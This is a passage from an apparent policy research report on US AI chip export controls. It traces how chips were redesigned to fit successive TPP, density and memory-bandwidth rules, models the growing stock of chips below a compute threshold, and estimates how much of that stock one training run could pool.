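The A800 and H800 immediately failed the new test, because their slower links no longer exempted them. Nvidia's next export chip, the H20, performs 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, or 1.3% below the 2,400 line. Its silicon has the same area as the H100's, 814 square millimeters, which gives it a density of 2.9, below the limit of 3.2 for chips in this range. The rule would have covered the H20 if it had the same TPP on less than 740 square millimeters of silicon.

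Nvidia gave the H20 85% less arithmetic performance than the H100, but kept the H100's fast links between chips and added faster memory. The rule no longer measured the speed of those links and had never measured memory.

### Gaming cards cut to fit

Only the TPP threshold of 4,800 applied to cards not marketed for data centers. The RTX 4090 exceeded it, with a TPP of about 5,280. Nvidia then sold Chinese gamers the RTX 4090 D, which has 11% fewer processing cores (14,592 instead of 16,384). This lowers the TPP to about 4,700 but leaves the memory unchanged.

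Nvidia did the same with the next generation in 2025. It advertised the RTX 5090 at 3,352 trillion operations per second and the Chinese version, the RTX 5090 D, at 2,375 trillion. Both figures are 4-bit speeds that include sparsity. Without sparsity, the TPPs are about 6,700 and 4,750. Nvidia again left the memory unchanged.

The gaming cards lost much less performance than the H20 because they started closer to the threshold. A fixed threshold takes away little performance when it first affects a product line, but each later redesign has to give up more as the unrestricted version moves further above the threshold.

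### December 2024 to August 2025: memory becomes a criterion

In December 2024 the United States began to control high-bandwidth memory itself, according to *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, a summary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. The limit was 2 gigabytes per second of bandwidth per square millimeter of the memory package. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, this generally permits the older HBM2 standard and restricts everything newer. But the limit applied only to memory sold separately, so a Chinese company could still buy an H20 with the newer memory attached. The rules of January 2025 kept this exception and the 2023 limits on TPP and density.

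The Institute for Progress proposed two ways to close the gap. The government could restrict any data-center AI chip that contained memory it already controlled separately, which would require no new definitions. Or it could add memory bandwidth as a third criterion alongside TPP and density, which would be easier to adjust as chips changed.

In April 2025, soon after the proposal appeared, Nvidia disclosed that the government now required a license to export H20s to China. The government relied on an existing ban on supplying certain chips for supercomputers there. The ban covered the H20 because it extended to the low category from 2022. The Institute for Progress calculated that about 2,700 H20s in one data center were enough to count as a supercomputer. Nvidia also told investors that the license requirement covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link bandwidth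 or a combination of the two.

The government began granting H20 licenses in August 2025. That month, Nvidia also released a second version of the RTX 5090 D, with 24 gigabytes of memory instead of 32 and 25% less memory bandwidth. Nvidia had not cut the memory in its earlier China-specific gaming cards and did so only after memory bandwidth became a criterion.

### January 2026: limits on TPP and memory bandwidth

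The first published rule to limit memory bandwidth on AI chips loosened export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review of exports to China for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The agency previously reviewed such applications with a presumption of denial. These chips still need a license, so they are not excluded chips as the term is used for an agreement.

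The rule names two products that qualify, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. Introl gives the MI325X a TPP of 20,800 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second, or 99% of the TPP limit and 92% of the bandwidth limit. The H200 is at about three quarters of both limits. The limits seem to be based on the specifications of existing chips.

A chip must be below both limits to qualify, whereas in 2022 lowering its link bandwidth was enough. The definition of memory bandwidth includes memory inside and outside the chip's package, both HBM and GDDR, and any bandwidth to memory that the exporter has not already counted as link bandwidth. Moving the memory elsewhere therefore does not remove it from the calculation.

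The Bureau of Industry and Security also limited this treatment to chips that were already on sale in the United States when it published the rule. This restriction does more to prevent redesign than either numerical limit, because a chip that a company later designs to fit the limits does not qualify. Exporters must explain any change to a model's specifications since its launch, and independent US laboratories must test samples from each shipment. The rule also caps sales to China relative to US sales.

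Exporters must report link bandwidth and memory capacity, but neither has a maximum. The MI325X has 256 gigabytes of memory, more than three times as much as the H100.

### Rules since January 2026

In April 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) extended a date in the notes to its chip category. In November, it announced a larger rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), covering data centers outside China that rent computing power to Chinese companies. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), covered chips need a license if the data center gives such companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. Data centers that share work over a network count together toward this limit.

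Morrison Foerster lists no new limits for individual chips among the rule's changes. The rule formally withdraws most of the January 2025 framework, which the government had never enforced. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the rule also removes a license exception for low processing performance.

The new total again leaves out memory. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100s or H200s. The 750 H200s would have 45% more memory bandwidth than the H100s. The agency wrote this rule less than a year after it treated memory bandwidth as important enough to limit.

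The agency, not Congress, set all of these limits. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to cloud computing. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, reported in February that Congress was still considering it. The bill concerns access to chips and sets no performance limits.

### What each redesign cost

This history may show that fixed metrics don't work, because companies design around whatever a rule measures. The next table shows what each redesigned chip kept, as a share of the original.

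| Redesigned chip | Original | TPP | Link bandwidth | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | A100 | 100% | 67% | 100% |
| H800 | H100 | 100% | 44% | 100% |
| H20 | H100 | 15% | 100% | 120% |
| RTX 4090 D | RTX 4090 | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| RTX 5090 D | RTX 5090 | 71% | 100% | 100% |
| RTX 5090 D, second version | RTX 5090 | 71% | 100% | 75% |

Nvidia consistently reduced the specifications the rule measured and largely preserved the rest. The H800 is the best evidence that this can make a rule ineffective, because it kept its full arithmetic speed and DeepSeek trained a leading model on H800s by adapting its software to their slower links. Del Sozzo and colleagues also doubt that export controls work in the long run. They cite British restrictions on textile machinery during the industrial revolution, which did not stop the technology from spreading to rival countries, and argue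 that controls encourage the restricted countries to develop alternatives.

The H20, by contrast, lost most of its arithmetic, because Nvidia had no other way to comply once the rule dropped its link condition. For pre-training, a buyer needs at least 6.7 H20s to replace one H100, along with the servers, space and electricity for them. The H20 is also poor value for pre-training. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the B300 offers 5.16 times as much TPP per dollar as the H20, but only 2.57 times as much as the H200. The Institute for Progress quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money was never the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

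Chips with a low TPP can still be used for training, though a run needs more of them. The Institute for Progress cites reports by the Chinese company Tencent that suggest the company trained Hunyuan-Large, a model similar in size to DeepSeek-V3, on H20s.

The second reading fits the evidence better when the aim is to limit pre-training. The 2022 rule failed because a chip could escape it by giving up an attribute that mattered less than arithmetic. The 2023 rule limited arithmetic but failed to limit inference. An agreement meant to limit inference too, or reinforcement learning that relies heavily on it, also needs a limit on memory bandwidth.

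For pre-training, the improvements that TPP misses are also bounded. The estimate that one H100-equivalent delivers 1.26 × 10^22 FLOP a year is based on 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of peak speed. Better memory and links cannot raise that share above 100%, and Epoch AI gives a range of 20% to 70% for machine-learning training. Switching to 8-bit numbers could double the peak. If excluded chips reached 60% of peak at 8 bits, each H100-equivalent would deliver about 3.8 × 10^22 FLOP a year. A training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would then need about 13,000 H100-equivalents for a year instead of 40,000, though no chip's TPP would have changed.

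## How the stock of excluded chips accumulates

The stock of excluded chips grows when manufacturers ship new ones and shrinks when old ones break or their owners discard them.

### The stock model

Let n be the number of excluded chips shipped each year, T the speed of each one in H100-equivalents, and d the yearly retirement rate. (In the ceiling model, d stood for a doubling time.) If S is the surviving stock, then over a year

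change in S = nT − dS

The first term is the capacity that new chips add, and the second is the capacity that retirements remove. A small stock loses little, so at first it grows by almost the full nT. As it grows, retirements take away more each year, until they cancel the additions. Growth then stops at

S = nT/d

Dividing by d is the same as multiplying by the average life of a chip. If 20% of chips retire each year, for example, chips last 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 years on average. T cannot rise while the threshold is frozen, so the stock can exceed this limit only if manufacturers ship more chips each year or chips last longer.

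Before it reaches the limit, a stock that starts from zero has the following size after t years, where e is about 2.718:

S(t) = (nT/d) × (1 − e^(−dt))

If one million excluded chips enter the stock each year, each with a speed of 0.25 H100-equivalents, and 20% of the stock retires each year, the stock approaches a limit of 1 million × 0.25 ÷ 0.2 = 1.25 million H100-equivalents. The three inputs are round numbers chosen for illustration. The table shows the path toward the limit, in thousands of H100-equivalents.

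| Year | Added in the year | Retired in the year | Surviving at the end | Ever made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 23 | 227 | 250 |
| 2 | 250 | 64 | 412 | 500 |
| 3 | 250 | 98 | 564 | 750 |
| 5 | 250 | 148 | 790 | 1,250 |
| 10 | 250 | 213 | 1,081 | 2,500 |
| 20 | 250 | 245 | 1,227 | 5,000 |

After five years the stock is about 0.79 million H100-equivalents. A training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would then need about 5% of the stock for a year, ignoring any losses from pooling the chips.

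Adding up every chip ever made gives 1.25 million after five years, 58% too high, and 5 million after twenty, four times the correct figure. The error can be much larger for an old product. TechPowerUp (2023) cites an estimate by Jon Peddie Research, a market-research firm, that more than 2.1 billion graphics cards have been sold since 2000. Jon Peddie Research expects fewer than 200 million to be in use in 2030.

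So far, counting dead graphics cards would distort an estimate of total computing power less than an estimate of the number of cards, because old cards were much slower. The GTX 580 of 2010 has about 1% of the TPP of an RTX 4090. Under a frozen threshold, however, a chip made at the ceiling in the first year is as fast as one made at the ceiling in the fifteenth, so counting either one after it has died overstates capacity by the same amount.

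### Changing the assumptions

The next table changes one assumption of the example at a time. Stocks are in millions of H100-equivalents.

| Assumption | After 5 years | After 10 years | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.79 | 1.08 | 1.25 |
| 2 million chips a year | 1.58 | 2.16 | 2.50 |
| Average life of 3 years | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Average life of 9 years | 0.96 | 1.51 | 2.25 |
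| Starting stock of 2 million H100-equivalents | 1.53 | 1.35 | 1.25 |
| Shipments growing 10% a year | 1.05 | 2.08 | none |

Doubling shipments doubles the stock at every date. Longer chip lifetimes also increase the stock, but more gradually. If chips last nine years on average instead of three, the stock's eventual limit is three times as high, but after five years the stock is only 58% larger because few chips have had time to wear out.

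A starting stock raises the early totals, but only 37% of it is left after five years and 14% after ten. If the starting stock is above the limit, the total falls even while factories ship new chips. This would happen if negotiators raised the threshold to just above the H100. Nvidia's chief executive put sales of the H100 and H200 outside China at 4 million through October 2025. If all of those chips became excluded at once, the stock would start at more than three times the example's limit.

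Growing shipments remove the limit. The stock eventually grows at the same rate as shipments, however quickly chips wear out.

### How long chips last

The evidence on chip lifetimes comes mainly from data centers and is far from conclusive. Epoch AI used two records of GPU failures to estimate how much Nvidia hardware is still running. Ostrouchov and colleagues (2017) followed the 18,688 Nvidia GPUs in the Titan supercomputer for six years and found an average of 2.9 years between failures for each GPU, or a yearly failure rate of 34%. Grattafiori and colleagues (2024) reported 268 GPU-related failures in 54 days of training Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s. That is one failure per GPU every nine years, or a yearly rate of 11%.

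Many of those failures were repairable, so both figures are lower bounds on how long a GPU lasts. Epoch AI chose an average life of five years, roughly the geometric mean of the two figures. The example's 20% retirement rate gives the same average.

However, the two models differ in when chips fail. Under a constant rate of 20%, some chips fail in their first months. Epoch AI assumes lifetimes that cluster around five years, with a standard deviation of 1.5 years, so very few chips fail early. With that pattern, the example's stock would be about 1.1 million H100-equivalents after five years instead of 0.79 million, and it would be within 1% of the limit by the eighth year. The limit stays the same because it depends only on the average life. The clustered pattern therefore gives a more cautious estimate for the first few years.

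Nvidia's Volta generation gives an idea of how the stock of a single weak product changes. Its main data-center chip, the V100, has a TPP of about 1,900. Epoch AI estimates that Volta capacity rose until early 2021, when it reached about 110,000 H100-equivalents. It stayed there for almost two years and had fallen to about 80,000 by late 2023. The decline is weak evidence of how long GPUs really last, because the estimate assumes a lifetime for them.

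Retirements hardly affect the total stock of AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database leaves them out on the grounds that recent sales are much larger than old ones. This is reasonable because Epoch AI found that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that growth rate and a 20% retirement rate, ignoring retirements overstates the stock by only about 22%. In the example, where shipments are constant, it overstates the stock by 131% after ten years. Ignoring retirements therefore works well for covered chips but can greatly overstate the stock of excluded ones.

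### Sales of weak AI chips

Several data-center chips on sale in 2024 had a TPP below 4,800. Epoch AI estimates their sales by quarter. Amazon designs Trainium1 and Inferentia for its own data centers, and Google designs the TPU v5e for its own.

| Chip | Speed in H100-equivalents | Sold in 2024 | Total in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 963,000 | 144,000 |
| Google TPU v5e | 0.20 | 1,451,000 | 288,000 |
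| Amazon Trainium1 and Inferentia (January to September) | 0.19 | 750,000 | 144,000 |

The TPU v5e alone added slightly more capacity than the 250,000 H100-equivalents a year in the example. The three rows total about 576,000, more than twice as much, so the example is modest even for data-center chips.

Epoch AI's estimates have 90% intervals that typically span a factor of two, and it calls the Amazon figures speculative. Its H20 count is close to the one million that analysts gave Reuters, but this only partly confirms the count, because Epoch AI calculated it by dividing revenue by a price taken from similar reports.

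Epoch AI also calculates H100-equivalents from 8-bit speed alone, unlike TPP. The two measures agree for most chips. But Google's older TPU v4 is no faster at 8 bits than at 16, so the database counts it as 0.14 H100-equivalents, while its TPP of about 4,500 implies 0.28. For such chips, an estimate of the excluded stock can be off by a factor of two even if the number of chips is known exactly.

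The Siyuan 590, made by the Chinese company Cambricon, may be the closest match to the example's chip. Epoch AI's *Methodology* rates it at 0.26 H100-equivalents and estimates sales of 25,000 in 2024 and 110,000 in 2025. Cambricon reportedly wants to sell 500,000 chips of all kinds in 2026. Published specifications for the Siyuan 590 conflict. A reported 8-bit speed gives a TPP of about 4,100, a report by the brokerage Bernstein gives 4,493, and a reported 16-bit speed gives 5,520. These figures fall on both sides of a 4,800 threshold, so regulators could not tell from them whether the chip was covered.

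We can't infer from sales of these products how many chips would ship under an agreement. Google's TPU v5e sales fell from 416,000 in the first quarter of 2024 to 301,000 in the last, as Google introduced a successor nearly five times as fast. Google had no regulatory reason to keep making the slower chip. If owners of faster chips had to accept inspections, demand for chips just below the threshold could last much longer.

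### Gaming cards

Gaming cards sell in far larger numbers. Manufacturers shipped 44.28 million desktop graphics cards in 2025, up from 34.7 million in 2024, according to Jon Peddie Research figures reported in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia dominates gaming GPU market with 95 percent share* (2026).

The counts do not include the cards' speeds, so estimating their total capacity requires assuming an average TPP. The 2025 shipments came to 2.8 million H100-equivalents if the average was 1,000, or 5.3 million if it was 1,900, about the level of an RTX 4070. A few of the most expensive cards would be above a threshold of 4,800 and should be left out, but either figure is still more than ten times the example's yearly addition.

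The number of cards in use gives a rough idea of how long people keep them. Peddie (2026), *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter*, forecasts that 193 million will be in use in 2030. At 44 million new cards a year, that implies an average life of 4.4 years. These forecasts change between reports, though. For 2029, Peddie (2025), *Global add-in board market*, forecast 152 million, while Peddie (2026), *Q1’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -0.6% from last quarter*, forecast 183 million. The 152 million figure implies a life of about 3.4 years.

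If shipments stayed at their 2025 level and cards lasted 4.4 years, the stock of gaming cards would approach a limit of between 12 and 23 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips it tracks totalled about 20 million by the end of 2025. In theory, the stock of gaming cards could eventually be comparable to that total.

Epoch AI, by contrast, leaves gaming cards out, partly because close to 90% of Nvidia's recent revenue came from data centers. But gaming cards provide much more nominal speed per dollar, so their share of revenue understates their share of total speed. Epoch AI's stronger reason is that gaming cards are less suitable for major AI work. They also belong to millions of people. The importance of the gaming stock therefore depends almost entirely on how much of it one training run could use.

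### The H20 order of 2025

A single purchase can noticeably enlarge the stock of excluded chips. In spring 2025, the Institute for Progress pointed to orders from the Chinese companies ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent for 1.3 million H20s, worth more than $16 billion. About a million H20s were already in China.

Scaled by the two chips' 16-bit speeds, in trillions of operations per second, the order's nominal capacity was

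1.3 million × 148 ÷ 989 ≈ 190,000 H100-equivalents

The Institute for Progress counted chips when it described the order as more than six times the size of Colossus, then the largest AI cluster. The order's total computing speed was roughly equal to that of Colossus, if we treat the chips in Colossus as H100s.

At 40% of peak speed, 190,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, nearly five times the assumed run of 5 × 10^26. An order of that size would equal about nine months of shipments in the example. If buyers never repeated it, about 37% of its capacity would be left after five years.

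The US government's license requirement of April 2025 interrupted the deliveries. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that spring. At about $11,400 each, that is about 400,000 chips, or 60,000 H100-equivalents, and it may include part of the order. The same think tank, IFP, noted in a later article that the administration had announced it would approve H20 sales. Licensing began in August. Epoch AI counts sales by chip and quarter, so its estimates do not show how many of the 1.3 million chips the three companies received.

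### Falling prices and rising shipments

Between 2006 and 2021, the GPU speed that a dollar could buy doubled about every two and a half years. Buyers usually took much of that gain as faster chips. Once chips reach a fixed threshold, they can't get faster without crossing it, so further gains have to come as lower prices for chips of the same speed.

If the price of a just-excluded chip halves every two and a half years and buyers spend the same total amount each year, shipments double every two and a half years. With shipments starting at the example's one million chips a year, the stock reaches 1.9 million H100-equivalents after five years and 8.3 million after ten, compared with 0.79 and 1.08 million at constant shipments. Each chip's speed is still capped, but progress in manufacturing now increases the number of chips.

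Constant spending is a strong assumption, and the history of graphics cards is evidence against it, because buyers chose fewer and more expensive cards. Shipments peaked at 116 million in 1998 and have since fallen by more than half. The 2.1 billion cards sold from 2000 to 2023 cost about $227 on average, while those shipped in the third quarter of 2025 cost about $733. The firm expects shipments to shrink by 2.5% a year from 2025 to 2030.

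The market for gaming cards is close to saturated, since most players need only one. If new cards stopped getting faster, players would have less reason to replace their old ones. Shipments would fall while lifetimes rose, so the number of cards in use might hardly change. Estimating how many people want a card is therefore safer than varying shipments and lifetimes separately.

Data-center buyers have no such natural limit, because a company can use thousands of chips. They also pay widely different prices for the same speed. The prices below cover only the chip or card.

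| Chip | Approximate price | Price per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| H20 (2024) | $12,200 | $82,000 |
| Siyuan 590 (2025) | $8,500 | $33,000 |
| H100 and H200 (2024) | $28,200 | $28,000 |
| TPU v5e (price paid by Google) | $2,700 | $14,000 |
| Average desktop graphics card (2025) | $733 | $6,000 to $12,000 |

Chinese companies bought almost a million H20s in 2024 at nearly three times the H100's price per unit of speed. They paid that much partly for the H20's fast memory, but also because they could not legally import anything better. An agreement that burdens covered chips could raise demand for excluded ones in the same way, even if the excluded chips did not get cheaper.

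It is also uncertain how quickly the price of a given chip falls. For its stock estimate, Epoch AI assumed a decline of 30% a year, based on anecdotal reports that A100s and H100s sold for about half their original price after two years. In its later sales model, the average price of an H100 or H200 falls from $30,700 in 2023 to $25,600 in 2025, or only 9% a year, although only the 2025 average includes the more expensive H200.

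Over short periods, prices and shipments can rise together. Jon Peddie Research predicted that the market for desktop cards would shrink by almost 10% in 2026 because of scarce supplies and expensive memory. But manufacturers shipped 24.3 million cards in the first half of the year, about 17% more than in the first half of 2025. Peddie suspects that people hurried to buy before prices rose further.

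### Electricity and the decision to retire a chip

Owners retire many working chips because newer ones do the same calculations with less electricity. Rahman (2024), in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, found that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips has doubled every two years. A TPP threshold doesn't limit energy efficiency. If chips at the threshold improved equally fast, a new one would use less than a fifth of the power of one made five years earlier.

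Prices also affect whether the owner replaces the old chip. Suppose one of the example's chips is as efficient as an A100, so its rated power is about 320 watts. Epoch AI estimates that a whole data center draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the old chip costs about $440 a year to run. A new chip would cut that by about $360 a year, or $1,800 over five years. If the new chip costs more than $1,800, the owner is better off keeping the old one, at least until space or power runs short.

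A company that already owns inefficient chips can save money by keeping them in service next to much better ones. An H20 has a rated power of 400 watts, and it takes nearly seven of them, using about 2,700 watts, to match one H100 that uses 700. Running those H20s costs about $3,700 a year, while buying and running the H100 costs about $6,100 a year if its price is spread over five years.

Electricity costs therefore lead owners to retire old chips only when replacements are also cheap. Falling prices add to the stock by raising shipments, but also reduce it by shortening the time that owners keep each chip.

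When a chip is no longer worth running commercially, however, its owner may sell or store it rather than destroy it. An actor determined to carry out a forbidden run might accept a high electricity bill, but getting enough power could be a bigger obstacle. The run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would need about 56 megawatts for a year on H100s and about 210 megawatts on H20s. A regulator who wants to know how many chips could be used should subtract only those that have failed or been destroyed, because using commercial retirement rates would underestimate the stock.

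### Missing data

The largest gap in the data is the speed of the gaming cards that people own, which alone moves the estimate from 12 to 23 million H100-equivalents. The second largest is how long those cards physically last. The failure records from Titan and Llama 3.1 cover GPUs under heavy use in data centers, while a gaming card may run for a few hours a day and then spend years in a drawer, where installed-base forecasts don't count it.

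PC Gamer's *The latest market data shows GPU shipments are holding up for now* (2026) cautions that Jon Peddie Research counts cards shipped rather than cards sold. Desktop cards are also only part of the consumer market. Peddie (2026), in *PC GPU shipments increased 10.4% Q-Q, up 1.1% Y-Y*, counts 75.5 million PC graphics processors of every kind in the second quarter of 2026, six times the number of desktop cards. Many of these are slow circuits built into ordinary processors, but the total also includes separate graphics chips in laptops.

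Data on data-center chips mostly omit weak products. Epoch AI's database treats sales of Nvidia's lower-grade L40 as zero and leaves out Meta's own chips. Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of its chips, most of which are probably early versions with a small fraction of an H100's speed. The database also starts in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the other companies. These choices barely affect an estimate of frontier computing power, but they leave out some of the chips that a threshold would exclude.

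The location of the excluded chips is also unknown. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page uses customs records to estimate that 72% of AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, but the estimate does not cover gaming cards.

An agreement would not necessarily fill these gaps. The verification method that Scher and Thiergart describe begins with an inventory of AI chips only, so regulators would still have to guess the starting stock of excluded chips. That stock shrinks over time while new chips keep shipping. A regulator who can collect only one figure for excluded chips would therefore learn more in the long run from yearly production than from a count of old hardware.

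## How much of the excluded stock one training run could use

A million excluded chips, each a quarter as fast as an H100, nominally equal 250,000 H100s. No training run would get that much work out of them. One actor could bring together only some of the chips, and those chips would lose time waiting for data and for one another. The usable share of the stock is therefore the product of two fractions:

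usable share = gatherable share × pooling efficiency

The gatherable share is the fraction of the surviving stock that one actor could gather. Pooling efficiency is the useful training work those chips do, divided by the work that covered chips with the same total nominal speed would do in one well-connected cluster. If an actor gathers 10% of the stock and pools it at 50% efficiency, the run can use 5% of the stock.

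Ownership and national borders determine what share of the excluded stock could be gathered for one training run, and nobody has measured that share. How efficiently the gathered chips could work together is an engineering question, and developers have published a good deal about it.

### Who holds the chips

Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that most AI chip performance, including that of covered chips, is in relatively few large data centers, although he expects the hardware to spread unless governments intervene. Excluded chips have more varied owners.

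Companies hold the weaker data-center chips in large batches. In spring 2025, for example, three Chinese companies had 1.3 million H20s on order. A government with authority over a few such companies might be able to use much of that stock.

Gaming cards belong to millions of people. If 193 million are in use in 2030, as Peddie forecasts, 1% of them is about 1.9 million cards. The largest open experiment with such hardware used far fewer. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Pluralis Research let volunteers help train a language model, Pluralis-8B, over the internet. In 40 days, 612 internet addresses asked to join and Pluralis admitted 208, with about 60 contributors active at a time. Together with Pluralis's own machines, they had the nominal speed of about 40 H100s. Pluralis turned most requests away for lack of room, so the experiment does not show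 how many cards an organizer could gather.

Many gaming cards would not have qualified. Pluralis required at least 24 gigabytes of memory on the card, 80 gigabytes in the computer and a download speed of 200 megabits per second. A 4,800 threshold would exclude both the RTX 4090 D, which has 24 gigabytes, and the RTX 4080, which has only 16.

One training run could probably gather only a small fraction of 1% of gaming cards unless their owners were forced to take part. For data-center chips within one country, the share could be tens of percent. Both figures are judgments, but they suggest that a small stock of H20s may matter more to a regulator than a much larger stock of gaming cards.

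### Why pooled chips lose work

Weak chips usually have little memory, so developers must split a model across more of them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a recent Chinese model, has 1.6 trillion parameters, according to *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report on training it further on Huawei chips. At 16 bytes per parameter, training it takes 25.6 terabytes of memory, not counting intermediate results. That equals the memory of 320 H100s, or of about 1,070 cards with 24 gigabytes each.

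Developers can reduce the memory they need. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports that training DeepSeek-V3 requires 199.5 gigabytes per GPU, or less than 80 after several memory-saving steps. These include recalculating intermediate results and moving data to the server's main memory, both of which take time.

Splitting the work into more pieces also increases the traffic between chips. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which contain hundreds of small sub-networks, called experts, and send each word fragment, or token, to only a few of them. If the experts are on different chips, tokens have to move between those chips. Huawei spread the experts of one large model over groups of four chips. *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) reports that for a smaller model, Huawei's engineers needed only groups of two, which reduced the traffic, and that they could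 also skip some of the recalculation.

How long this traffic takes depends on the links. Avraham and colleagues put link speeds at hundreds of gigabytes per second inside a server, tens of gigabytes per second between servers in a data center, and hundreds of megabits per second over the internet. The median contributor to their run could download about 88 megabytes per second, roughly a ten-thousandth of the speed of an H100's links. They estimate that with ordinary training methods, chips on home connections would spend tens of minutes exchanging corrections after each step, while in a data center the whole step takes less than a second.

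If chips cannot calculate while they communicate, the share of time they spend idle is

idle share = communication time ÷ (calculation time + communication time)

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run in which sites computed for 20 minutes (1,200 seconds) and then took 70 seconds to exchange results, so the idle share was 70 ÷ 1,270, or 5.5%. It was this low because the sites exchanged results only once every 30 training steps and compressed them more than 146-fold.

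The formula also shows that a given delay wastes a smaller share of a slower chip's time, because the chip takes longer over the same calculation. The H20, which has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed and the same links, should therefore work well when pooled. Gaming cards are much less suited to pooling because they combine moderate speed with poor links and little memory.

Failures become more frequent as the number of chips grows. Meta's training of Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. With four times as many chips and the same failure rate per chip, the interval would be about 46 minutes. In ordinary training, every chip waits for all the others at each step, so one slow chip delays the rest, and one broken chip halts the run until engineers restart it from a saved copy.

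Weak chips also need more power and space for the same work. If they lose time to pooling, the work requires more chips, which adds to the electricity bill and the floor area.

### Weaker chips in a single cluster

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, whose links Nvidia had slowed to comply with export rules. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) explains that the company adapted by avoiding the model-splitting method that needs the most traffic inside a server, and by designing the model so that each token went to experts on at most four servers. It also scheduled much of the communication to happen during calculation.

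The run reached 38.9% or 43.7% of the chips' peak 16-bit speed, depending on how one counts part of the arithmetic. Both are close to the 40% assumed for an H100, so slow links seem to have reduced DeepSeek's training speed very little. Still, in each 19.9-second training step, chips spent about 2.06 seconds waiting for work from other chips, and communication occupied up to 20 of the 132 processor blocks on each chip. The percentages also overstate how fully the chips were used, because DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the peak speed is twice as high.

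The H800 is as fast as an H100 at the arithmetic of training, so we can learn little about slow chips from DeepSeek's experience. Huawei's Ascend 910B provides better evidence, because it is usually rated at about a third of an H100's speed. In *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), Huawei's Pangu Team describes training a model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 Ascend chips at 30.0% of peak speed, which is between 69% and 77% of DeepSeek's utilization. An earlier setup with about 4,000 chips reached only 18.9%, less than half of DeepSeek's. The team attributed the low utilization to communication, memory and uneven distribution of work among the experts, and engineering raised it by more than half.

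Huawei has also done training runs that used more FLOP than some draft agreements would allow. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) reports that Huawei trained a model with 135 billion parameters on 13.2 trillion tokens, using 8,192 Ascend chips. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so the run used about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, ten times the lowest threshold proposed for a ban. In *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a model with over a trillion parameters that China Telecom and Huawei also trained on 8,192 Ascend chips. Liu, Wang and colleagues claim near-linear scaling, meaning that doubling the number of chips almost doubles the work done.

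Huawei makes these chips and has a commercial interest in showing that they work well, and all the utilization figures come from the developers. The clusters were also much smaller than the assumed run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would need. At a third of an H100 each, 8,192 Ascend chips nominally equal about 2,700 H100s, while the run needs 40,000 for a year. Still, developers have now trained several large models on weaker chips, and a loss of about a quarter seems realistic for a purpose-built cluster.

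### Training across distant sites

Developers have recently trained increasingly large models over ordinary internet connections. The table shows how much efficiency they lost relative to training in a single cluster. For the first three runs, the loss is the share of time the sites spent communicating instead of calculating. For Pluralis-8B, it is the shortfall in tokens processed per unit of nominal chip speed, compared with a cluster of H100s training a similar model.

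| Run | Parameters | Sites | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | up to 14, with 8 H100s each | 17.9% |
| SparseLoCo test (2025) | 8 billion | 15, with 8 H200s each | 4.3% |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | up to 20, with 8 B200s each | 5.5% |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | about 60 contributors at a time, plus Pluralis's own machines | 37% |

Idle time fell by more than two thirds from INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B, although the model was seven times as large. But the first three runs used some of the fastest chips available, with eight at each site joined by fast links, so they test the effect of distance alone. Only Pluralis-8B also used consumer hardware, and its loss was several times as large. Even there, 55% of the contributors' machines were RTX 4090s and RTX 5090s, which both exceed 4,800 TPP, the RTX 5090 by about 40%.

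In the Pluralis run, the loss was greater in the middle sections of the model, where volunteers supplied most of the machines. Those sections reached only 19% to 22% of peak speed, compared with 36% to 39% for the beginning and end, which Pluralis ran on its own data-center machines. Part of this loss arose because Pluralis gave the middle sections spare capacity in case volunteers left. Avraham and colleagues counted 607 departures in 40 days. The spare capacity let training continue and recover without intervention, even after many volunteers left at once.

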